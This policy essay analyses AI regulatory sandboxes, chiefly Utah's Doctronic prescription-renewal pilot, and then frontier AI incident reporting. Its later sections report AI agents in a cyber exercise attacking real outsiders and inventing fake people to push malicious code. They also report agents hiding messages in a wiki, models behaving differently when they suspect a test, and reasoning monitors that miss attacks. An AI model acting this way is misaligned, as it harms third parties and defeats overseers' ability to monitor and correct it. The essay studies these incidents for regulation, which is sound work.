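Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can set aside a state rule for one product for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The parties signed the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, though its title still includes the word "draft".

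A patient proves their identity and photographs the prescription label or pill bottle. The system compares the photograph with a national database of prescriptions. The AI then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illnesses, and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose, and the list of about 190 permitted drugs excludes controlled substances.

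The state's licensing division agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline clinicians merely because their names appear on the renewals, as long as they don't deal with the patient directly. Some telehealth rules don't apply either, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to each patient. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

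Utah did not waive patients' right to sue, which should give Doctronic a reason to look for errors. But the company stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May 2026 the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

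### Phases and monthly reports

The agreement let the AI work more independently in stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician had to check every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would check every renewal after it was sent. From then on, they would check 5–10% of renewals each month.

A sample that small can measure common errors but will usually miss rare ones. Suppose the AI makes 2,000 renewals in a month and two are dangerous. If physicians check 5% of the renewals, they have about a 10% chance of catching at least one of the dangerous ones.

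Each month Doctronic must report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must also send observations from its own physicians, complaints, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. The request counts show exposure, meaning how many requests the AI handled, which many reporting conditions leave out.

The agreement's weakest clause is the one on harm, which requires Doctronic to report only those adverse outcomes of a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". The Right to Try Act similarly requires drug companies to report only the events they know about. The agreement doesn't require Doctronic to contact patients a month later to ask what happened, so the company may never find out if a patient on a blood thinner has a serious bleed and goes to hospital.

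Even if follow-up were perfect and none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases came to serious harm, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as about 1 in 400, by the rule of three. The first 250 patients also provide little evidence about how the AI performs alone, because a physician had approved each of their renewals.

About three months after the launch, the office published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received two monthly reports and knew of no serious safety incident. It had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because Doctronic would measure most of them in later phases. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

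According to the update, the office and Doctronic had adjusted the scope of data collection "by mutual agreement" to put core safety measures first. That may have been sensible, but it means outsiders can't rely on the published agreement to know what Doctronic reports. The office could solve this by publishing each change as it happens.

### Benchmarks without pass marks

Doctronic wrote the benchmarks into its own proposal, which became part of the agreement. They include the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The proposal doesn't give a pass mark for any of them.

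The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says companies do not set their own benchmarks, because the office and the licensing agency must approve what they propose. But without a published pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether 91% agreement was a success. Drug researchers who register a trial in advance have to name the outcome that will decide it, and Utah could similarly have published a minimum agreement rate before the first patient took part.

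The office later changed one condition for moving to the second phase. According to the FAQ, the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, although the signed agreement counts patients. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250 prescriptions. This is an improvement, because the original 250 might have included hundreds for blood pressure and only two for blood thinners. Doctronic's drug list has at least nine classes, so if these are the groups, physicians would check at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group had advanced.

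Counting prescriptions instead of patients means that one unusual patient can affect the results several times. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so 150 prescriptions could come from 50 patients.

### What the first five months showed

The state published results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. When the AI recommended renewal, the first physician to review the case agreed 91% of the time and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, the other 9%. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, physicians thought 69% of the cases the AI passed to them needed a physician and that the AI had been too cautious in the other 31%.

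Combined, these figures give an agreement rate of about 85% between the first physician and the AI across all cases. The disagreements that matter most for safety, renewals that the AI recommended but the physician did not accept, made up about 6.5% of all cases.

A higher figure, 97%, is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians approved. The second physician reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the 91% that the first had approved, and had questioned 9% of those, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the AI's recommendations. The same AI's agreement rate could therefore be 83%, 91% or 97%, depending on how the state counts.

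Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If the 91% agreement rate came from 100 recommended renewals, the true rate could plausibly be from 84% to 95%. With 500, the range would be 88% to 93%.

Fierce Healthcare also reports that the reviewers were Doctronic physicians. They questioned one recommendation in eleven, and there is no evidence that they were lenient. But an employee may hesitate to reject the company's main product, and a physician who knows what the AI recommended may be inclined to accept it. The physicians also judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a recent fainting spell, the physician might not have known to ask either. A stronger test would have an outside physician interview a random sample of patients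 without seeing the AI's recommendation.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This could mean that the AI is about as good as a physician, or that physicians often disagree about renewals, which would make agreement a poor measure of safety. To tell which, the state would need to know what happened to the patients.

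A company could also raise its agreement rate by having the AI hand off more of the difficult cases. Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended 72 renewals, and the first physician questioned about 6.5 of them. If the AI had handed off ten of those 72, including five that the physician questioned, the agreement rate would have risen from 91% to about 98% without its judgement improving. Utah publishes the share of cases the AI hands off and how often physicians thought it too cautious, so outsiders could notice such a change.

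Doctronic may instead have its AI approve more renewals. Its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, says the company can "tune the system" to do so where physicians found it too cautious. If it does, the 91% figure will apply to an earlier version, and physicians should check every renewal by the new version until they have a new figure for it.

### Is 91% a fall from 99%?

Before the launch, Doctronic had reported much higher agreement with physicians. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Pavelle and Oskowitz co-wrote the study.

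The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the AI got worse. The urgent care study compared the AI's treatment plan with a clinician's, usually for a new problem such as a sore throat. In the pilot, patients want to renew a drug they already take, often for a chronic disease, and a physician decides whether the AI has gathered enough information to renew it safely. A kidney test from six months ago can matter a great deal when renewing a blood pressure drug, though it may not matter when treating a sore throat.

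The standard for "aligned" may also have been loose. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the 500 cases, so the treatment plans must have aligned in most of the cases where the diagnoses differed. This is possible because different infections may need the same treatment, such as rest and fluids. But it makes the 99.2% figure weak evidence about renewals, and Utah had no figure for renewals themselves when it signed the agreement.

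### The medical board's demand to stop

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each refill requires a clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects or may no longer need the drug. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its benchmark results with the board, so it is odd that nobody told the board before the launch.

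The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and complained that the board should have agreed on it in a public meeting. They also invited the board to review the data and future proposals.

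The board's warning about unsupervised renewals did not yet apply, so stopping the pilot would have prevented little immediate harm. But physician review during the first phase did not address the board's concern about the later ones, in which the AI would act before a physician reviewed its decisions.

The office's May memorandum addressed another criticism, that the AI can't see a patient's full health record. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to either allow access to the record or have a free video visit, and record why they declined, rather than require one of these for every renewal. The office reasoned that pharmacists and telehealth services already renew prescriptions without full records, and that a requirement would exclude many of the 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider. But it conceded that records matter most in chronic disease, which is the pilot's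 main use.

The memorandum defends the drug list partly by saying that it excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but later proposes that patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list, have a recent blood test on file. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns. The office has since removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital. Outsiders can make this kind of criticism because the signed agreement includes the full drug list, whereas NHTSA blacked out Zoox's routes.

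Concern spread beyond Utah, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to urge strong safeguards. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The state has started an independent evaluation, including a check of Doctronic's reported data. That check should show whether Doctronic counted correctly, but it can't reveal harm that nobody recorded. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. The agreement's first year began at signing, so only about two months of it remained. There was no public evidence yet on how the AI performs without a physician's prior approval.

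### Stricter terms for newer pilots

Utah added three health pilots in October 2026. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AI could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health will go further than Doctronic by issuing initial prescriptions for mild acne.

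The table compares Doctronic's original agreement with the terms for Nolla. Those terms come from the office's FAQ and from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| Term | Doctronic, October 2025 | Nolla, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review before a prescription is issued | A physician, for 250 patients | Two independent physicians, for 100 patients |
| Review afterwards | Every renewal for 1,000 patients, then 5–10% | Daily for 500 patients, then a weekly sample |
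| Pass mark for agreement | None stated | At least 95% |
| Serious harm | Report it if the company learns of it; no deadline stated | Report it within 24 hours; the AI returns to full physician review |
| Outside checks | None required of the company | Independent auditors examine decision logs |

(ASCO AI in Oncology mentions only one physician in Nolla's first stage, and the FAQ gives slightly different intervals for the later reviews.)

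Nolla must also show that the AI never missed a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to block the prescription or pass the patient to a human. Doctronic's 91%, based on the first physician's verdict, would have failed the new 95% standard, while the 97% figure would have passed. The standard therefore needs to specify whether one physician's approval is enough.

The automatic return to full review protects patients, but a company that reports a serious event could lose its autonomous service for weeks. The company therefore has a reason to argue that the event was not severe or that the AI didn't cause it. Independent access to the logs makes this harder. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, treats the outside evaluators as a main feature of the new round.

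The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) starts Nolla's year when the service opens, whereas Doctronic's year began more than two months before it had a patient. Like Doctronic, Nolla arrived with an impressive figure, saying that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations.

### What other sandboxes publish

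Utah gives the public more access to information than most sandboxes do. It publishes its signed agreements and must report to the legislature before 30 November each year on its findings and the agreements in force. People can request other documents under the state's public records law.

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines, but it remains liable for harm to others. When the company leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what the authority learned. The public can read this report only if both the company and the authority agree. A company has more reason to agree when its report is good, so the published reports will probably make the products look safer than they are.

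Each national authority must also write an annual report that covers incidents and lessons, and publish at least a summary. The company cannot veto this report, so it is the better source of public evidence, although a summary of ten projects may not reveal which one caused an incident. The sandboxes were originally due to open by 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone the deadline to August 2027. The first annual report is due a year after a sandbox opens, so some countries may publish nothing until the second half of 2028.

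A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 created a sandbox where companies can test systems for up to 36 months. Companies must report every three months on performance, how they are reducing risks, and user feedback. The state agency reports to the legislature once a year on the number of participants, the overall performance of their systems, and changes it recommends to the law. It must protect trade secrets and other sensitive information. Legislators may therefore learn that the systems performed well on average but not that one of them performed badly.

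The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2025, would let a company obtain a two-year waiver of federal rules and renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The White House's science office would run the waiver programme and report to Congress, and the bill would protect companies' confidential business information. If a company could describe its error rate as confidential, the public might learn only that a waiver existed. A better law would list the facts that a company may never withhold, such as serious incidents and how much its system was used.

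### Britain's sandbox and the money it raised

The best-known study of a sandbox's effects comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox in 2016 in which companies could test new financial products on real customers. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) compared companies that entered it with similar companies that didn't, and with companies that entered later. Companies that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years, and their chance of raising any capital rose by about half.

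Because the regulator had chosen both the early and late entrants, comparing them was a good way to account for its selection of promising companies. But the study measured success with investors, not whether customers lost money or bought products they didn't understand. Investors may have treated admission as a sign of quality, or expected fewer problems with the regulator later. Either would help a company raise money whether or not its product was safe.

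The regulator's own 2017 review had a similar emphasis. It reported that about 90% of the companies that completed tests in the first group were moving towards a wider launch, and that at least 40% had received investment. These are reasonable measures for a programme meant to encourage innovation, but they do not measure whether the sandbox stopped harmful products.

### Do pilots produce evidence for lawmakers?

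Supporters of sandboxes say legislators can write better rules after seeing a technology in use. The Utah Department of Commerce describes its 12-month tests as a way to gather data on AI's real-world impact, and the office says gathering evidence is its main reason for these agreements.

The Doctronic pilot has produced some useful evidence. Utah now knows that the AI passes on more than a quarter of requests and that physicians most often object because they want more information. It has used what it learned to write stricter terms for later companies. However, much of what it learned came from criticism by physicians and pharmacists, which the state could have received before the launch by publishing the draft.

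The pilot has not yet shown whether patients are better or worse off than with ordinary renewals, which is the question that matters for a permanent law. The office admits in its memorandum that nobody can judge the system's safety with confidence, partly because the people who choose to use it may differ from other patients. It also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their drugs as prescribed. Easier renewals could save lives even if the AI makes some mistakes, but agreement rates can't show whether lives are being saved.

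A comparison would need far more patients than the 1,250 covered by the first two phases of the Doctronic agreement. Suppose, with rates invented for illustration, that 1% of patients have a serious drug-related event within three months of an ordinary renewal, and AI raises this to 1.5%. Researchers would need about 7,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The state could make the comparison easier by linking renewals to hospital and pharmacy records, which would also reveal harm that patients never reported to the company.

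A more basic objection is that if legislators judge a sandbox by how many companies join, its managers have a reason to report success and to avoid terms that put applicants off. Utah had about 40 new proposals to consider when it briefed the medical board. A state that publishes embarrassing results could also lose applicants to states that don't. Pavelle says that Doctronic has spoken to regulators in Arizona, and that Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes.

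Utah's conduct so far only partly fits this objection. The department praised the pilot in the title of its announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, which is an awkward start for a neutral test. But the office also published the physicians' disagreements and admitted that it had no robust evidence of benefits. In the data sheet released with the results, it wrote that it wasn't rushing to make the AI less cautious.

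Legislators could reduce the pressure by giving the final evaluation to a body that doesn't recruit companies or depend on the programme's growth, such as a state auditor. They could also require the office to announce before each pilot which results would lead it to keep the old rule. Ending a pilot on those grounds would earn the office more trust than a long list of participants would.

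## What frontier AI developers report and what outsiders can check

Utah can count Doctronic's renewals because they all follow roughly the same steps. The same frontier model may answer a homework question or spend hours trying to break into a test network, so it is much less clear what a regulator should count. No frontier developer appears to hold a conditional exemption yet. But general laws already require developers to report some incidents, and in 2026 developers and outside testers published several unusually detailed accounts of what went wrong.

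### Reports to California and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act sets safety duties at a tenth of that scale. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and others have signed a Code of Practice that explains how to comply with it, while Meta declined and must show compliance in another way. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, set out the incidents that developers must report:

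| Law | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury because a developer lost control of a model | 15 days |
| | A catastrophic risk that becomes real | 15 days |
| | Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury | 15 days |
| | A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls | 15 days |
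| | Any of these, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the 24-hour report goes to an authority suited to the incident, such as the police. EU reports go to the European AI Office. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but has a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours.

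A California incident report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, according to the statute's text on CounselStack, a legal database. Signatories to the EU Code must report much more, including the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures, and must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. Neither list includes how much people used the model, so an official who receives three reports from one developer and one from another can't tell which developer has more incidents relative to use.

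The public doesn't see the California reports. The law exempts them from public records requests, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also send the state confidential summaries, normally every quarter, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents, using only anonymous, aggregated information. With so few developers, even aggregated information may be enough to identify one unless the office leaves out most of the detail.

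Outsiders can read each large developer's safety framework and the reports that accompany new models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, those reports must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of any outside evaluators. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, so it may learn of something the developer missed or left out.

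A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a fine of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. The same maximum applies if it breaks a promise in its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. California protects employees who report a violation of the law, so an employee who reveals that managers skipped a safety test has much clearer protection if the framework promised that test.

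### What is the equivalent of a crash?

A car crash usually leaves damage, and often a police report and an insurance claim, but many of the harms a general-purpose model might contribute to leave nothing comparable. Three kinds of event could take the place of a crash.

**Misuse that got through** occurs when someone gets help with a crime despite the model's safeguards. This may be the most serious kind, and it is the easiest to miss, because the user is satisfied with the answer and has reason to hide the misuse. The count also depends on how many people try. If a criminal group targets one developer for a month, that developer's figures will get worse even if its safeguards are the best in the industry.

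**Harmful unrequested actions** matter mainly for agents, which are models that work through many steps using tools such as a web browser. They are the closest equivalent of a crash because they leave a log and often affect someone outside the company, who may complain.

**Near misses** are attempts that a safeguard or an alert person stopped. They happen more often than actual harm, so they can show a trend sooner. But a developer with better monitoring will find more of them, so counting them could make careful companies look worse and discourage care, as with disengagements.

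In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

Mythos 5 exceeded the limits in 21% of its runs, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models never exceeded them in 44 runs between them, but by the rule of three, their combined rate could still be as high as about 7%.

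Even these simple figures depend on what counts as one event. AISI says the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained effort, so the total could reasonably be 19, 10 or close to one. The runs weren't fully independent either, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Formulas such as the rule of three assume independence. That assumption usually holds for robotaxis, because one car's crash doesn't make the next car more likely to crash, but one agent's misbehaviour can give others the means to copy it.

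SB 53 probably wouldn't have required anyone to report this incident, because nobody was hurt, no catastrophe occurred, and Mythos 5 tried to deceive strangers rather than its developer. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so most of the EU's categories don't fit well either. A law that requires reports only after serious harm will leave out most of the near misses a regulator could learn from.

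### What is the equivalent of a mile?

Suppose that in one month a developer's models handle a million chat sessions and 1,000 agent runs of 20 hours each, and the agents take ten harmful unrequested actions. (The numbers are invented.)

| Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|
| All sessions, including agent runs | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Agent-hours | 1 in 2,000 |
| Agent runs, counting each as one task | 1 in 100 |

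All three rates are accurate, but a developer that is free to choose between them will probably publish the first. It can also halve that rate without changing its agents by attracting twice as many people who want recipes, which is like adding easy freeway miles.

Reporting mistakes per agent-hour avoids disclosing the recipes, but it makes faster models look worse. If a new model makes the same number of mistakes per task and works twice as fast, its hourly rate doubles. Reporting mistakes per task avoids this problem, although a developer could lower its rate by counting one large job as fifty small ones.

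The fairest of the three is probably the number of tasks, sorted by how long each would take a skilled person and by what the agent could access, such as the open internet, a company's files or a bank account. Access matters at least as much as task length. AISI gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the 21% figure can't be applied to Mythos 5 in ordinary use.

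### Searching for events nobody noticed

Developers keep far more complete records than most drug companies or hobby pilots do, but someone still has to search them. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed another company's systems. Anthropic found three similar incidents involving its own models. One company's disclosure led a rival to look for the same fault, which is also the purpose of confidential pooling in aviation.

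The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic later explained in an assessment of these incidents that it had overlooked the set of transcripts (logs of what a model wrote and did) containing it, in which the model also had internet access. It found them in August while preparing material for outside investigators. Under SB 53, the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that takes seven months to find one hasn't missed the deadline. The Right to Try Act has the same weakness.

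Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and an AI model reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, because one model attacked the same target in four of them. Seven in 481 million isn't a useful rate, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access. The denominator should be the number of runs in which a model had both a difficult security task and a working internet connection.

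A developer may also find an incident and not disclose it. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public.

### Two accounts of the July incident

In the most serious of AISI's runs, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

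In its first account, published in August, AISI acknowledged its own mistakes. It had no monitoring designed for the exercise, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't finish the task without going beyond its limits. But agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too, so the error doesn't fully explain their behavior.

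On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published a longer analysis. AISI had set up the exercise and Anthropic had made the model, so each would look better if the other's work was to blame. Because both analyses cover the same transcripts, neither organization can as easily give a self-serving account.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the main run in detail and then the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded its limits. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) adds experiments and a comparison with other models, including OpenAI's.

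For their main experiment, the researchers took the model's own summary of its progress just before the attack and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it attacked every time, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

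Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people. A regulator therefore can't find out how a model behaves by giving it a questionnaire.

AISI could compare models from different companies, but it couldn't say whether Anthropic's training had caused the problem, because that would require the detailed information about training that a developer has. For its assessment of the four earlier incidents, Anthropic searched its training data and examined activity inside the models. It found no single root cause, but found that adding certain training exercises reduced the kind of biased reasoning it had seen.

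AISI and Anthropic also shared findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. AISI has arranged for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to review the transcripts independently.

Early accounts can be wrong even when a company is trying to be open. In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It has since withdrawn that explanation and says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. A regulator that wants prompt reports should expect such corrections and require a second, fuller report, as NHTSA did after Cruise's crash.

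### Models that suspect a test

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models attacked less often and that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The models may be better trained, or they may recognise a test and behave well because of it. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, made no attacks in AISI's replays of the incident, but its reasoning more often raised the possibility that it was being tested. AISI excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much.

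The resulting error can be large. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 10% of the tasks it treats as real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 90% of tests, the testers will see harm in 1% of their runs. If it suspects only 10% of real tasks, its users will see harm in 9%. (These numbers are invented too.)

In Anthropic's replication of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic is cautious about this result because one could argue that those models did nothing wrong, since attacking a simulated target harms nobody and security staff do it every day. A regulator would have the same difficulty interpreting such behavior.

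AISI recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault anyway, and the July incident supports this. Mythos 5 often described real people as simulated, often for bad reasons. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which pointed towards a simulation. Anthropic found something similar in its own incident. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same evidence without the rest of the task.

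Good behaviour is therefore only weak reassurance when a model suspects it is being tested, though bad behaviour is still a warning. This makes data from real use especially valuable for frontier AI, and a permit that produced such data would give a regulator evidence that tests alone can't provide. However, models sometimes state that they are in a simulation during real use too.

### Why a count of admissions would mislead

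Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and sometimes they write that they are about to break a rule. A regulator might be tempted to require a monthly count of these statements because they are easy to search for and sound incriminating.

A training error could make such a count misleading. Suppose a developer wants to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes, but accidentally applies the penalty to what the model writes in its reasoning. The model can then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

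The number of shortcuts on the same set of tasks might change like this (the figures are invented):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | 900 | 300 |
| Not mentioned | 100 | 200 |
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 500 |

A regulator counting only the shortcuts the model admits to would see a 67% improvement. The true improvement would be 50%, and the number of unadmitted shortcuts, which are the hardest to catch, would have doubled. A regulator with access only to the model's reasoning could not discover this, because it would have nothing to compare the reasoning with.

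The change in this example is accidental, but a developer whose permit depended on a low count of admissions would have a reason to make it on purpose, or at least not to look hard for such accidents.

Searching for admissions also misses many attacks when nobody has tampered with the reasoning. In AISI's replays, models mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

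A model's reasoning is still worth reading, since it can lead an investigator to an event or help explain one. But a reporting condition should count the actions recorded in the model's logs. It should also require developers to disclose any training that rewarded or penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning, so that readers know when a fall in admissions is weak evidence of better behaviour.

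### METR's access to Anthropic

METR also investigated, without payment, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster progress leaves less time to find a dangerous ability before a stronger model arrives. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

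METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The public evidence for this is an index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

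Outsiders can't check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

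The assessment is still much more useful than a company's unsupported claims. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on that material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers had no such guide when NHTSA blacked out the measurements that Zoox had to supply before expanding its fleet.

But METR's access depended on Anthropic's permission. Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. A regulator could remove some of this pressure by making access a condition of the permit and specifying the checks in advance.

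METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

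The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it did not say how close that estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A regulator can prevent this softening by requiring a company to give its estimate and range whenever it reports which side of a threshold it is on.

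METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. The more basic problem, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, so an auditor has little to verify. If so, a regulator would have to define the claims before hiring anyone to check them.

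In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress ask for the full version. That would help legislators, but the public would still have to trust someone else's reading of the evidence.

### Findings too hazardous to publish

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is an ordinary commercial reason, but it can also be a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast. A regulator can't always tell which reason led to a redaction, and a company may honestly have both.

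Some findings are more directly hazardous. A report on how a user got past a model's safeguards, or on exactly what the model then explained about a weapon, could help the next person do the same, whereas a report on how a robotaxi hit a lamp post doesn't help anyone cause a crash. Aviation and drug regulators rarely face this problem, so their publication practices can't simply be applied to AI.

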